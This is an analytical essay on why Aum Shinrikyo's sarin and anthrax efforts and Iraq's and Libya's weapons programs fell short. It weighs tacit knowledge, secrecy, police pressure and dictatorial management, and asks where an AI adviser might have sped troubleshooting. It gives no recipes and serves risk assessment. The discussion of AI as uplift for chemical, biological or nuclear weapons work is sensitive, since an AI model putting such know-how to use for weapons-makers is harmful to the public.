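The plant had a serious accident in July 1994 and stopped operating that December. Fumihiro Joyu, one of the six leaders, tried unsuccessfully to recruit a Russian chemical engineer with experience of making sarin to fix its problems. This is the clearest sign in Aum's history that its leaders thought they lacked expertise and were willing to look for it outside the group.

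Aum then destroyed its sarin because it feared a police search. When its leaders expected a large raid in March 1995, they hurriedly prepared the subway attack with lower-quality sarin. Danzig and colleagues believe that many more people would have died if Aum had kept its earlier stock or had spread the later batch more effectively.

The chemical effort also failed often, both at the plant and in several botched assassination attempts. But it had two advantages for troubleshooting. Engineers with relevant knowledge were easier to find in chemistry than in biology, and chemists could quickly check what they had made, while Aum's biologists never knew for certain what they had.

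### Missing skill and the wrong specialist

Most accounts attribute the biological failure partly to a lack of practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's remark at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. Endo had trained in viruses, and his knowledge of bacteria seems to have been mostly theoretical. Bleek also thinks the case shows the importance of tacit knowledge.

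Sandbrink uses Aum to argue that AI could help a struggling weapons program. In this account, a key reason for the anthrax failure was that Endo could not turn the harmless bacterium into a dangerous one, even though he had relevant written instructions. An AI model might have supplied the small adjustments that such instructions leave out and combined knowledge from several fields. Sandbrink expects it to help much less with manual skill.

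The same example can support the opposite conclusion. An adviser who could answer Endo's questions might have helped if he failed because the instructions were incomplete, but much of the problem would have remained if he failed because he had little experience handling bacteria. Nobody can tell which, because Endo never gave the researchers his account.

Endo may not have got as far as Sandbrink supposes. Two former members told Danzig's team that the group knew its bacteria were harmless and planned to alter them. Bleek considers the team's reconstruction of that plan plausible but speculative, and thinks the work was almost certainly beyond Aum's abilities. Danzig and colleagues could not establish whether he ever had a dangerous form of the bacterium.

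Aum's members were similarly uncertain at the time. After the 1990 attacks failed, they blamed the toxin, the sprayers and the wind. Endo insisted that his material was good and blamed the sprayers, while others thought the bacteria were at fault. A competent adviser might have helped them troubleshoot by telling them which explanations fitted the evidence.

But an adviser could have worked only with what Aum had observed, and some of that was hard to interpret. Nakagawa tested the toxin on mice and saw no sign of poisoning, but some of the mice died anyway, which left him unsure. Other evidence was clear even to a non-expert. One member fell into a tank of the supposed poison, nearly drowned, and did not become ill. Aum's leaders had good reason to doubt the toxin, but they went back to it in 1993 and again in 1995 without finding out what was wrong.

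Aum also had the wrong specialist in charge. Danzig and colleagues point out that a government or company can advertise for the person it needs, but Aum chose from members it already trusted. An AI adviser with broad knowledge could have partly made up for this by giving a virus researcher some of what a bacteriologist knows, without letting an outsider into the secret. This seems the most plausible way AI might have helped Aum.

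The chemical program is a rough comparison, because Tsuchiya's training did fit his task and he got results. But the two tasks also differed in difficulty, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the choice of specialist mattered.

### Secrecy and fear of the police

Aum kept the main work within a small circle of senior members. This protected the secret but left them with no one outside the circle to give a second opinion on their failures. The members doing the work also judged it, and they had reasons to defend it. A private adviser would have helped with this problem if Aum had trusted the adviser to keep quiet and had described the failures honestly.

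Secrecy also did damage that advice could not have undone. For fear of attracting attention, Aum avoided obvious suppliers and built equipment, often badly, that it could have bought. Danzig and colleagues think thrift and a belief in self-sufficiency also played a part. Better advice might have improved what the members built, but they would still have been afraid to buy anything better.

The police held Aum back even though they investigated it weakly and did little after someone found an Aum badge in the murdered lawyer's home. Aum shut down both programs after the arrests of 1990, stopped spraying in Kameido when officials and neighbours complained, and later destroyed its sarin. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that fear of punishment ever made the leaders reconsider whether to have such weapons. But that fear repeatedly made them lose time, equipment and material.

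No technical adviser could have removed this pressure. An adviser might have helped Aum recover faster after each interruption, but in early 1995, for reasons unrelated to know-how, Aum threw away sarin that its own chemists had successfully made.

### Haste, rank and a leader nobody could contradict

Asahara's followers believed he was the only fully enlightened person alive and treated his orders as the will of God. This made it easy to start and fund a weapons program, but it also let him demand an attack before anything was ready. His deputies set production targets far beyond what the group could manage, and rushed work led to accidents.

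Rank within Aum depended heavily on religious standing. Endo's devotion and success in raising money earned him a high rank, which kept his program going despite its failures. Tsuchiya had more relevant skill but much less power. He told the researchers that in April 1994 he had objected to a production method he considered worse than his own. Murai reprimanded him severely, and Tsuchiya had to use the other method. Tsuchiya attributed this outcome to his low rank.

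This is Tsuchiya's account of a dispute with colleagues, one of whom was also a main source for the study, and it may flatter him. If it is broadly right, Aum already had sound technical advice on this point and rejected it. An outside adviser would have made a difference only if Murai did not know which method was better and was willing to be told. The leaders might have given an AI's advice more weight than a junior chemist's, but they could have ignored it too.

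Senior members also exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara, according to CNAS, which made it harder for him to learn of problems. After the biological failures, he decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their efforts.

Some scholars treat this atmosphere as a main cause of the failures. Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) argues that a paranoid and sometimes violent group, prone to fantasy, is a poor setting for sound scientific judgement. The blogger's notes on the article add that Aum's scientists ate badly, slept too little and regularly took LSD, and that the leaders interrupted the main work to pursue the Ebola virus and a laser weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, a later study of its engineering projects, also blames fantasy, ideology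 and erratic leadership. Aum bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for a nuclear bomb, and sent members to Serbia to look for the inventor Nikola Tesla's notes on earthquake machines.

An honest adviser could have told Asahara that the earthquake machine was hopeless. This could have helped Aum if he had then moved the money and people to the chemical program, but he might have dismissed the adviser as part of the conspiracy he imagined against him.

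### Would good advice have changed the outcome?

Scholars agree on most of these causes but draw different lessons from them. Rosenau concluded that large-scale biological attacks are much harder than officials had claimed, and that groups like Aum may be the least able to carry them out. The interviews came a decade later but did not overturn his main point about the biological program.

Bleek gives more weight to incompetence, arguing that Aum struggled as much because of its own bungling as because the task was hard, so a better-run group might do better. Yet Bleek also thinks the biological program had more than enough reasons to fail. Even if Aum had obtained dangerous bacteria, it would probably have had trouble growing them. If it had managed that, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to the product, and its crude methods of spreading it would have made few other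 people ill. Bleek worked on the early stages of the CNAS study and draws heavily on it, so the two are not independent sources.

If Bleek is right, one good answer from an adviser would only have moved the biological program on to its next failure. To change the result, the adviser would have needed to help with one problem after another for several years, while the leaders kept the work going and let the staff learn from their mistakes. An AI model could offer such continuing help more easily than a textbook could, but Aum's leaders did not give their scientists the steady support or freedom they would have needed to use it.

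Danzig and colleagues are the least reassured by Aum's failures. They emphasise that the group kept returning to these weapons, changed its approach after setbacks and eventually killed people despite its mistakes. They think terrorists mainly need time for trial and error. Nakagawa told them that Aum would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. He knew the program well, but he was a doctor rather than a chemical engineer, and the plant had not yet produced anything.

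On this reading, an adviser who shortened the trial and error would have been dangerous, more so in the chemical program than in the biological one. By 1994 Aum had a chemist who could make the agent, but its large plant did not work. Its leaders knew they needed technical help and were looking for an engineer to provide it.

Haste had caused many of the plant's faults, and an engineer who found them would also have had to persuade Asahara to wait while members fixed them. Even then, Aum might have closed the plant for fear of the police before it produced anything. Advice could have improved Aum's chances of making sarin on a large scale, but the evidence does not show that it would have been enough.

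## Why did Iraq's and Libya's weapons programs fall short?

Unlike Aum, a private group that had to hide from the police, Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi were states with oil revenue and national research centres. Each still spent decades on nuclear technology without producing a weapon. Iraq did make chemical and biological weapons, and it used the chemical ones in war.

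The best-known explanation for the nuclear failures comes from Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics* (2016). *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), her summary of the book, argues that both rulers had weakened their own states so much that those states could not run a complicated technical project. If she is right, technical advice would have dealt with only part of the problem.

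### Iraq's nuclear program and the Israeli raid

Iraq bought a research reactor, usually known as Osirak, from France in the 1970s. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make material for a bomb, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981.

Iraq may not have had a weapons program before the raid on the Osirak reactor. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a secret weapons program. According to a summary of her account in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq had been acquiring technology that might later have served a weapon, but the effort was drifting, its political backing was inconsistent, and the reactor was poorly suited to the purpose.

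Braut-Hegghammer finds that the raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes a classified State Department assessment from August 1981, weeks after the raid. Officials judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily by limiting its access to materials and technical assistance, but that it might have increased Iraq's interest in getting a weapon. The raid and Iraq's war with Iran together ended Iraq's work with European nuclear companies.

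Saddam responded by expanding the program. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, he committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear site. Iraq then had a large, well-funded program with trained staff, but it had lost many of the foreigners who might have helped when something went wrong.

### The missed deadline of 1987

In 1985 the program's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. They put most of their resources into a single method of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the form that a bomb needs.

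Two years later the method was still not working properly. In April 1987 Jafar Dhia Jafar, the program's scientific leader, presented a quarterly report to the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) describes him as nervous and the report as far more detailed than earlier ones. Pilot trials were not giving reliable results, and the program would miss its deadline. It could not easily switch to another method because it had neglected the alternatives to concentrate on this one.

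The first commissioner to respond asked whether anyone would report this to Saddam, and nobody did. The discussion lasted hours, and senior participants later called it the most stressful meeting of the program.

By April 1987 Iraq's weapons program was struggling, and finding out why its trials were unreliable was a troubleshooting problem. But the scientists did not treat it as only a technical problem, because they would all be in danger if Saddam found out about it. Braut-Hegghammer writes that they spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays instead of solving the problems together. They joked that they were working on "unclear physics", because they did not always know what they were supposed to do.

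The program was reorganised in 1987, and Saddam was still not told. When the scientists could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another government agency. This was a serious mistake, because that agency's head was Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, and Saddam put him in charge of the nuclear weapons program. Kamil was known for brutality towards his staff. He became so frustrated that he threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but he never did.

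Kamil also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help from abroad and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. The program began to make some progress in the late 1980s. Braut-Hegghammer links this to the reorganisation, but the foreign purchases came at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of better management from that of better equipment.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and then began a crash effort to build a weapon. That autumn Kamil told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having one, which was untrue. The 1991 Gulf War ended the program. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

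Nobody can test that judgement, and the program's own forecasts had been poor. Other accounts may make Iraq look more advanced than it was. The Modern War Institute's article dates the start of Iraq's work on turning nuclear material into bombs to 1987, the year Jafar told his colleagues that they could not yet enrich uranium reliably. Still, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported further evidence of how mature and significant the program had been before 1991. SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group* reproduces these findings.

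### Chemical weapons, which Iraq did make

Iraq's chemical weapons program also operated under Saddam, but it succeeded. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops for much of the 1980s. In March 1988 it used them against the Kurdish town of Halabja in northern Iraq, killing thousands of people.

The *Iraq Survey Group Final Report* (2004) found that Saddam and many other Iraqis considered chemical weapons proven. They believed the weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran, which had far more soldiers, and had helped deter the American-led coalition from advancing to Baghdad in 1991. Whether or not they were right, no other Iraqi weapons program of this kind had such a record.

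Several things made the chemical effort easier. Iraq could buy much of what it needed from foreign companies, including West German ones, while export controls on chemicals and chemical equipment were weak. The army was fighting a war, wanted the weapons at once, and accepted products that were often poor. Its use of them frequently showed the program whether they worked. The nuclear scientists had no such test, so they could promise a breakthrough for years before anyone outside the program could tell whether they had made one.

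Weak institutions cannot be the whole explanation, because the chemical program did not fail under Saddam's rule. Poor management probably does the most damage where a task has many stages and the people in charge cannot easily check the results. Aum's chemists also got further than its biologists, which fits this pattern.

### Biological weapons, made late and never used

Iraq's biological program falls between the other two. A first attempt in the 1970s achieved little, and the government closed it in 1978. Iraq started again in the mid-1980s with a small group of scientists, including Rihab Taha, a biologist with a British doctorate. By the Gulf War, it had a production plant at Al Hakam, south-west of Baghdad, and had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

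Iraq never used these weapons, and specialists have doubted that they would have spread their contents effectively. Until 1995, Iraq denied having had an offensive program. It revealed much more that August, after Kamil fled to Jordan. United Nations inspectors destroyed the Al Hakam plant the following year.

UNMOVIC (2007), the second of two UN bodies that inspected Iraq, compiled a compendium of more than 1,000 pages on Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. A chapter of *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, also by UNMOVIC, covers the links between the programs and gives examples of the support they received. Iraq's second biological weapons effort started inside the chemical weapons organisation, so its scientists did not have to build everything from scratch.

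A small Iraqi team that began in the mid-1980s had weapons of some kind within about six years, which is fast compared with the Soviet and American veterans' accounts of how long the work takes to learn. But Iraq may have been able to fill bombs without knowing how to make weapons that worked as intended. It never used the weapons, so it never found out. An outside adviser might have told the scientists that their weapons were weaker than they thought, though the scientists might not have passed this on to Saddam.

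### Libya starts from almost nothing

Libya was one of the poorest countries in the world when Gaddafi seized power in 1969, but oil soon gave the new government money. It first tried to buy a finished weapon. According to Braut-Hegghammer's Libyan case study in *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013), Gaddafi's deputy approached China in 1970, and Libya reportedly approached India too, but neither country sold it one.

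Libya set up an atomic energy organisation in 1973. In 1977 it agreed to buy a research centre with a reactor from the Soviet Union, and the centre opened at Tajura, near Tripoli, in 1981. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger. A committee overseeing the work at Tajura reportedly met every week, and Gaddafi promised whatever resources it needed.

Libya's program had far fewer people than it needed. Egyptian experts who worked at Tajura in the 1970s said they had to persuade the Libyan government to send students abroad to learn nuclear science. The students came back highly capable and understood what a weapons project would require, but there were too few of them to run one. Libya hired foreigners, many of them Egyptian, to fill the gap. When Libya and Egypt came into conflict in 1977, some of the Egyptian scientists went on strike and apparently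 won better conditions.

Braut-Hegghammer describes daily life in the program as chaotic. Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and the government could hardly dismiss them when it had so few. Telephones, photocopiers and expensive laboratory equipment broke, and nobody knew how to repair them. Staff left other equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. Libya could not filter the reactor's cooling water, so the pipes filled with sand.

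Most of what outsiders know about the secret part of the program comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. It reported its findings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, May 2004), a follow-up with the same title (IAEA, August 2004) and a longer overview (IAEA, 2008). Inspectors visited Libyan sites, examined equipment and interviewed Libyan scientists and members of the network that had supplied them. Libya cooperated but had few documents from the 1980s, and said it had lost many in repeated reorganisations. The IAEA could say only that Libya's account of much of the early history did not conflict with the other evidence.

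The reports describe repeated purchases that failed. In 1984 Libya ordered a modular uranium-processing plant from a company in the Far East. It arrived without assembly or operating instructions, and one part never came. Libya stored the modules at several places around Tripoli for years and moved most of them to one site for assembly only in 1998. Staff tested the plant without uranium in early 2002. The government then moved it again to keep it secret and never put it into operation.

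Another supplier sent detailed designs for four nuclear facilities on microfiche. The IAEA found that the most sensitive sections were missing, and the numbering of the two storage boxes suggested that there had been others. Some of the engineers who drew the designs told inspectors they knew that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the customer was. Libya could not easily have asked them questions about the designs. Libya said it had not chosen sites for the four buildings.

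Training went no better. In the mid-1980s, four Libyan students went abroad for a planned year-long course in a relevant branch of chemistry but attended for only three months.

### What the Khan network sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who helped his country build its nuclear weapons and then secretly sold the same technology to others. His network of dealers and workshops offered Libya, its largest customer, the centrifuges that Pakistan used to enrich uranium. The network was the closest thing in this history to an outside technical adviser.

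Libya had already tried to develop a centrifuge without Khan. A European expert worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until about 1992, but Libya told the IAEA that they never produced a working one. The table shows what Khan's network then offered or supplied and what Libya did with it.

| Date | From the network | What Libya did |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | An offer to sell centrifuge technology | Declined, because it lacked the people and industry to use it |
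| 1989–1991 | An agreement, followed by some drawings and components | Set up a committee to study them, but a UN embargo in 1992 stopped the deal |
| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more | Got a single machine to run by October 2000 and began to connect others |
| 2000–2003 | Two centrifuges of a more advanced type, then many parts for an order of 10,000 | Left the parts in their boxes |
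| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon | Took no steps even to assess them, by its own account |

Libya placed its main order after it revived the program in 1995. Braut-Hegghammer puts the price at between $100 million and $200 million. Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant that it could simply switch on. The network bought parts and services in 13 countries, and the IAEA concluded that its existence was "of decisive importance" to Libya's secret program.

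Libya received advice along with the goods, but the advice was incomplete. Foreign experts trained Libyans in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East in general skills such as welding and quality control. Libya said that nobody gave its staff practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. The disks that Libya later handed over held full sets of drawings, along with manuals for assembly and testing. Staff could therefore read how to put a machine together but had probably never watched anyone do it, much like the British laser builders who worked from articles alone.

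In 1984, a senior Libyan official heard Khan describe what the work would involve and realistically decided that Libya was not ready. The Libyans later told the IAEA that the information Khan supplied in their first deal was not worth what they had paid for it.

Some evidence suggests that Libyan staff learned from experience after 1997. Once they had complete machines, they got one running within about three years, which they had failed to do in a decade with the European expert. They started to install groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but in April 2002, before any group was complete, the government moved the equipment to another site for security reasons. Fear of discovery had also interrupted Aum's work.

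Late and incomplete deliveries partly explain why Libya left boxes unopened. The parts for the large order began to arrive in quantity only in December 2002, a year before Libya gave up the program, and foreign authorities seized more parts aboard the ship *BBC China* in October 2003. Essential parts were still missing, so even a skilled customer could not have assembled complete machines from what Libya had received.

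Libya's handling of the weapon documents is harder to explain. The IAEA was surprised that Libya put so much effort into enrichment but had not checked whether the documents were credible or whether it could use them. Inspectors looked for signs of weapons work at universities, institutes and factories, and found none. They concluded that Libya could not design or make the components of a nuclear weapon.

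### Why Libya gave the program up

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was abandoning its nuclear weapons program. The United States and Britain had been talking with Libya since the late 1990s about other disputes, including the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libyan negotiators raised the weapons programs in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, and by the autumn the three governments had agreed on how to dismantle them.

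Braut-Hegghammer attributes Libya's decision to give up its nuclear program more to a long-running argument within Gaddafi's government than to the invasion of Iraq, which some people credited. She accepts that the invasion may have affected the timing. Reformers wanted an end to sanctions and better relations with the West, while military leaders and others feared that giving up the program would leave the country exposed. She describes the program as a hedge in case diplomacy failed. The cost of buying on the black market also counted against it. Technical failure made the program easier to trade away, because the costly plant Libya would give up was not yet working, but nobody has shown that failure alone would have ended the program.

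Estimates of Libya's progress differed widely. American officials first described the program as much more advanced than they had expected, but two years later an American commission on intelligence dismissed it as the "court jester" of countries seeking nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors thought that Libya was three to four years from starting its enrichment plant. In 2013 Braut-Hegghammer rejected the court jester description, arguing that the Khan network could have helped Libya overcome several of its difficulties fairly quickly, but in 2016 she wrote that the Libyan program "never even got close".

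### Weak states and badly informed rulers

In Braut-Hegghammer's explanation, a dictator who fears rivals stays in power by weakening ministries and other formal institutions so that nobody in them can challenge him. A weapons program needs those same institutions to plan it, supply it and check its results. Without them, the ruler can still order a program to begin, but he cannot find out how it is going. Scientists who are afraid of him tell him only what they want him to know.

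Gaddafi dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s, in what he called a cultural revolution. Saddam instead built a large state full of competing agencies, each of which could blame the others when something went wrong. Both men knew that their scientists were keeping things from them and tried to add controls, with mixed results. The damage was worse in Libya, where less of the state remained.

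If this is right, tacit knowledge was scarce partly because of how the two countries were run. Libya had few engineers because its government had not invested in training them. Iraq had able scientists, but they had reasons to hide a failure from anyone who might have helped correct it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's idea of organisational knowledge offers a similar explanation for biological weapons.

One weakness of this argument is that much of the new evidence comes from participants, who have reasons to blame the system for the failure and not themselves. Braut-Hegghammer herself also thinks Iraq came close to success, which suggests that weak institutions slow a program down more than they stop it. Her later summary in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* describes Iraq's program as interrupted on the threshold of a breakthrough and only Libya's as failing. North Korea, another dictatorship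 built around one family, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so one-man rule alone cannot explain failure. The argument therefore has to rest on the weakness of the state beneath the ruler.

### Bombing, inspections, sanctions and lack of skill

Other accounts put more weight on outside pressure. For Iraq, the most obvious example is bombing. The 1981 raid deprived Iraq of a reactor and its European partners, but it also gave Saddam a reason to spend far more on the program. The raid doesn't explain why the scientists hid their problems in 1987. The 1991 war was much more decisive, because it ended the program when, in Braut-Hegghammer's view, it was just beginning to work.

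Inspections had little to do with the failures of the 1980s. Inspectors were shocked by what they found in Iraq after the Gulf War, which means that earlier inspections had missed most of it. Inspections after the war had a large effect. The Arms Control Association credits the IAEA with getting a fairly complete picture of Iraq's nuclear program and dismantling it, despite Iraqi attempts to mislead the agency. In February 1999 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq still had meaningful amounts of material for a weapon or the means to produce it, though it could not be absolutely certain.

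Sanctions help explain why Iraq did not restart its weapons programs. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and, as far as the evidence showed, never resumed production, because Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes the group's finding that he hoped to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild. He also wanted to preserve his nuclear scientists' knowledge, but the group found that Iraq's ability to restart the nuclear program declined steadily after 1991. This decline is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that know-how held mainly by people fades when they stop using it.

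The UN embargo of 1992 stopped Khan's first delivery to Libya and left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and took some of it. Without the embargo, Libya might have had its first working machine several years sooner. But Libya's program had been failing for about ten years before the embargo, and Libya had turned Khan away in 1984 because it lacked trained people.

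Lack of skill is the strongest rival explanation for Libya and a weaker one for Iraq. Libyan officials gave it as their reason in 1984, and everything the IAEA later found fits it. Iraq had skilled people, but its main problem in 1987 was that they could not make one particular method work reliably. They may have lacked some of the know-how, or the method may have been a bad choice that they could not safely admit. Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests some of each.

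In Iraq, the raid made the route to a weapon harder, fear and rivalry slowed the scientists, and war stopped their work. In Libya, the first problem was a shortage of trained people, which bad management and the embargo made worse.

### What an AI adviser might have changed

Khan's network sold machines, documents and some training, and an AI model could supply only part of this. It could not have delivered the parts missing from Libya's order, but it could have explained the manuals and answered questions at any hour, whereas the network's training took place on short visits abroad and left out the practical work. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges when it had barely run one, which suggests that the network also had a reason to sell the country more than it could use.

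For about ten years, Libya had an expert on hand who could stand beside the technicians and watch them work, which no chatbot can do, but it still did not produce a working centrifuge. This suggests that expert advice may not be enough to rescue a struggling program. The evidence is not conclusive, because too few records survive to show whether the expert, the workshops or the Libyan staff were most at fault. Studies of other countries suggest that foreign help can even hinder a program.

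Advice would have done little to solve many of Libya's problems. No adviser could have stabilized the electricity supply or made absent scientists come to work. Libya did not even ask whether the weapon documents it received were any good, and an AI can't help people who don't ask it questions. In the long run, an AI might have helped most by teaching, because few Libyans understood the work. But that would have taken years, and the government never supported the program steadily.

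Iraq was in a better position than Libya to use an AI adviser. Its scientists knew enough to describe their failed trials and judge the answers, and they had a large program ready to act on them. A scientist who was afraid to admit a problem to a rival agency or to Saddam might also have admitted it to a machine if he believed that nobody else would read the conversation, though in a police state he might well have doubted that.

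A ruler might also use AI to check on his own scientists. Saddam knew nothing about nuclear science and had no institution that could judge whether a report was sound. He could have used a model to learn from the April 1987 report that the program was in trouble, but the scientists never gave him that report. He could have analyzed only the selective accounts they did pass on, although a model might have helped him see, for instance, that a promised "breakthrough" was undefined.

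Better advice would also have had to work quickly. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq was heading for a weapon in the mid-1990s, then in April 1987 it was still roughly eight years away, and the Gulf War began less than four years later. For Iraq to have a weapon by then, an adviser who arrived on the day of Jafar's report would have had to cut the remaining time by more than half while the scientists were fighting among themselves. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, a much smaller reduction would still have brought an Iraqi bomb forward by a year or two.

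## How often is missing know-how what stops a weapons program?

Iraq and Libya failed in different ways, and two cases cannot show which kind of failure is most common. Nuclear programs allow the best comparison because states have started only about 17 serious ones and scholars have studied most of them. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans asked how many had succeeded and how long they took.

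Hymans, a political scientist, counted only cases in which a government had decided to build a bomb, not just explored the idea. He measured the time from that decision to the first successful test, or to a usable weapon if the state did not test. For programs that failed, he measured the time until the state gave up.

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Six failed, and Iran's outcome was still open when Hymans wrote.

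If a lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, later programs should have done better than earlier ones. The Americans had nobody to copy in 1942, but by the 1970s many of the scientific secrets were public, and most states that wanted a bomb had already run a research reactor for years.

The sample is small, however, and the average of 17 years covers programs of very different lengths: South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Hymans counts North Korea's years up to its 2009 test because he judges that the 2006 test failed. He warns that all lists of past programs are unreliable, although he found the same trend in other lists.

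Most of the early programs were in developed countries and most of the later ones in developing countries, while Japan, Sweden and other technically strong states never went beyond exploring the idea. Because the mix of countries changed, the slowdown does not mean that building a bomb became harder.

### Why did later programs do worse?

Hymans thinks political interference in scientific work is a large part of what stops nuclear weapons programs. In his account, a nuclear project runs well when its scientists have enough resources, control their own work and care about the result, usually out of national pride. These conditions are more likely where strong institutions stop leaders from meddling in technical decisions. Where one man rules through personal loyalty, he can easily overrule his experts or promote flatterers, and the more he wants the bomb, the more likely he is to interfere.

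In his 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans uses China as his main example of good management in an unpromising setting. He describes how General Nie Rongzhen put scientific skill ahead of political reliability and shielded the staff from Mao Zedong's campaigns. China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting its program and three years ahead of schedule. Two years later Mao began the Cultural Revolution, which sent leading scientists to work on farms and delayed the country's nuclear submarine project. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished the bomb before the Cultural Revolution began.

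He also considers other explanations. Lack of money does not explain the failures well, since Iraq spent about a billion dollars, and the countries that failed were on average richer per person at the start than those that succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, when the slowdown began. But its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, as the Iraqi case showed.

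In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), reviewers of Hymans's book accepted that programs had slowed down and that bad management was one cause, but two of them doubted how much it explained. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union, whose leader faced few strong limits, built a bomb faster than any country except the United States. He also thought Hymans had dismissed other causes too quickly, including how badly leaders wanted the weapon.

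Gaurav Kampani goes further in his criticism of Hymans, arguing that Hymans's own evidence shows Mao interfered more in China's bomb project than Saddam did in Iraq's. Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani blames Jafar, the program's scientific leader, for an authoritarian style, for keeping colleagues from sharing information and for insisting on a poor technical choice. He adds that Iraq had too few technical staff and weak industry, and that Hymans cannot easily explain why Iraq's missile, chemical and biological programs did better under Saddam.

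Hymans replied that institutions make good or bad management more likely but do not determine it, which is why a manager like Nie could make such a difference. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting which programs will fail. It also leaves more room for technical problems as a cause of failure. If Kampani is right about Jafar, part of Iraq's problem was a scientist's mistaken judgement, which an outside expert might have challenged.

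### Small teams that managed on their own

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) seems to contradict Hymans. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the history of the gas centrifuge in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could develop a basic version without foreign help. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his estimate that the work needs only a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians.

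Officials had suspected this long before. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, a contractor told the American government that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build an enrichment plant, and would need help from more experienced countries only if it wanted to finish sooner.

Kemp looked at whether countries could master one stage of the work, while Hymans looked at whether they ended up with a bomb. Many of Kemp's countries, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never tried to build a weapon, so they would not appear among Hymans's cases.

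Kemp also accepts that organisation can be an obstacle. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he says running a research and development program is the part that is still hard, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions. He expects such institutional problems to stop only a small group of future programs, whereas Hymans thinks they are normal in states that now want the bomb.

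Kemp's findings suggest that missing know-how is not usually what stops a program. If small teams in many countries acquired it through their own work, an AI adviser would mostly have saved them time. The states that could not acquire it needed a working research organisation, which is much harder to get from an adviser than know-how is.

### When foreign help slowed programs down

States have had human advisers for as long as there have been nuclear weapons, and the results give some idea of what to expect from AI. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery cites at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 and argues that they achieved surprisingly little.

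Montgomery's main case is the Khan network, starting with Pakistan. The centrifuge plans that Khan brought there from Europe were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not include the reasons for the design choices. Pakistan dropped work already under way to use them, and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to match. He quotes Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a basic machine themselves. The comparison is not exact, because Pakistan's machine was more complicated, but Pakistan chose that machine because of the foreign help.

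Khan's help also exposed his customers' programs. They used the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges through Khan's network ended up slowing proliferation.

Hymans reports that an earlier study by Montgomery, *Stop Helping Me*, found statistical support for the view that foreign help does little for badly run programs and can harm them. Fuhrmann disagrees. He thinks Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would probably have done better if they had trained more people through peaceful nuclear cooperation. The question is hard to settle with statistics because, as Montgomery himself notes, the states that seek help are often those least able to use it. Some of them might have done even worse without it.

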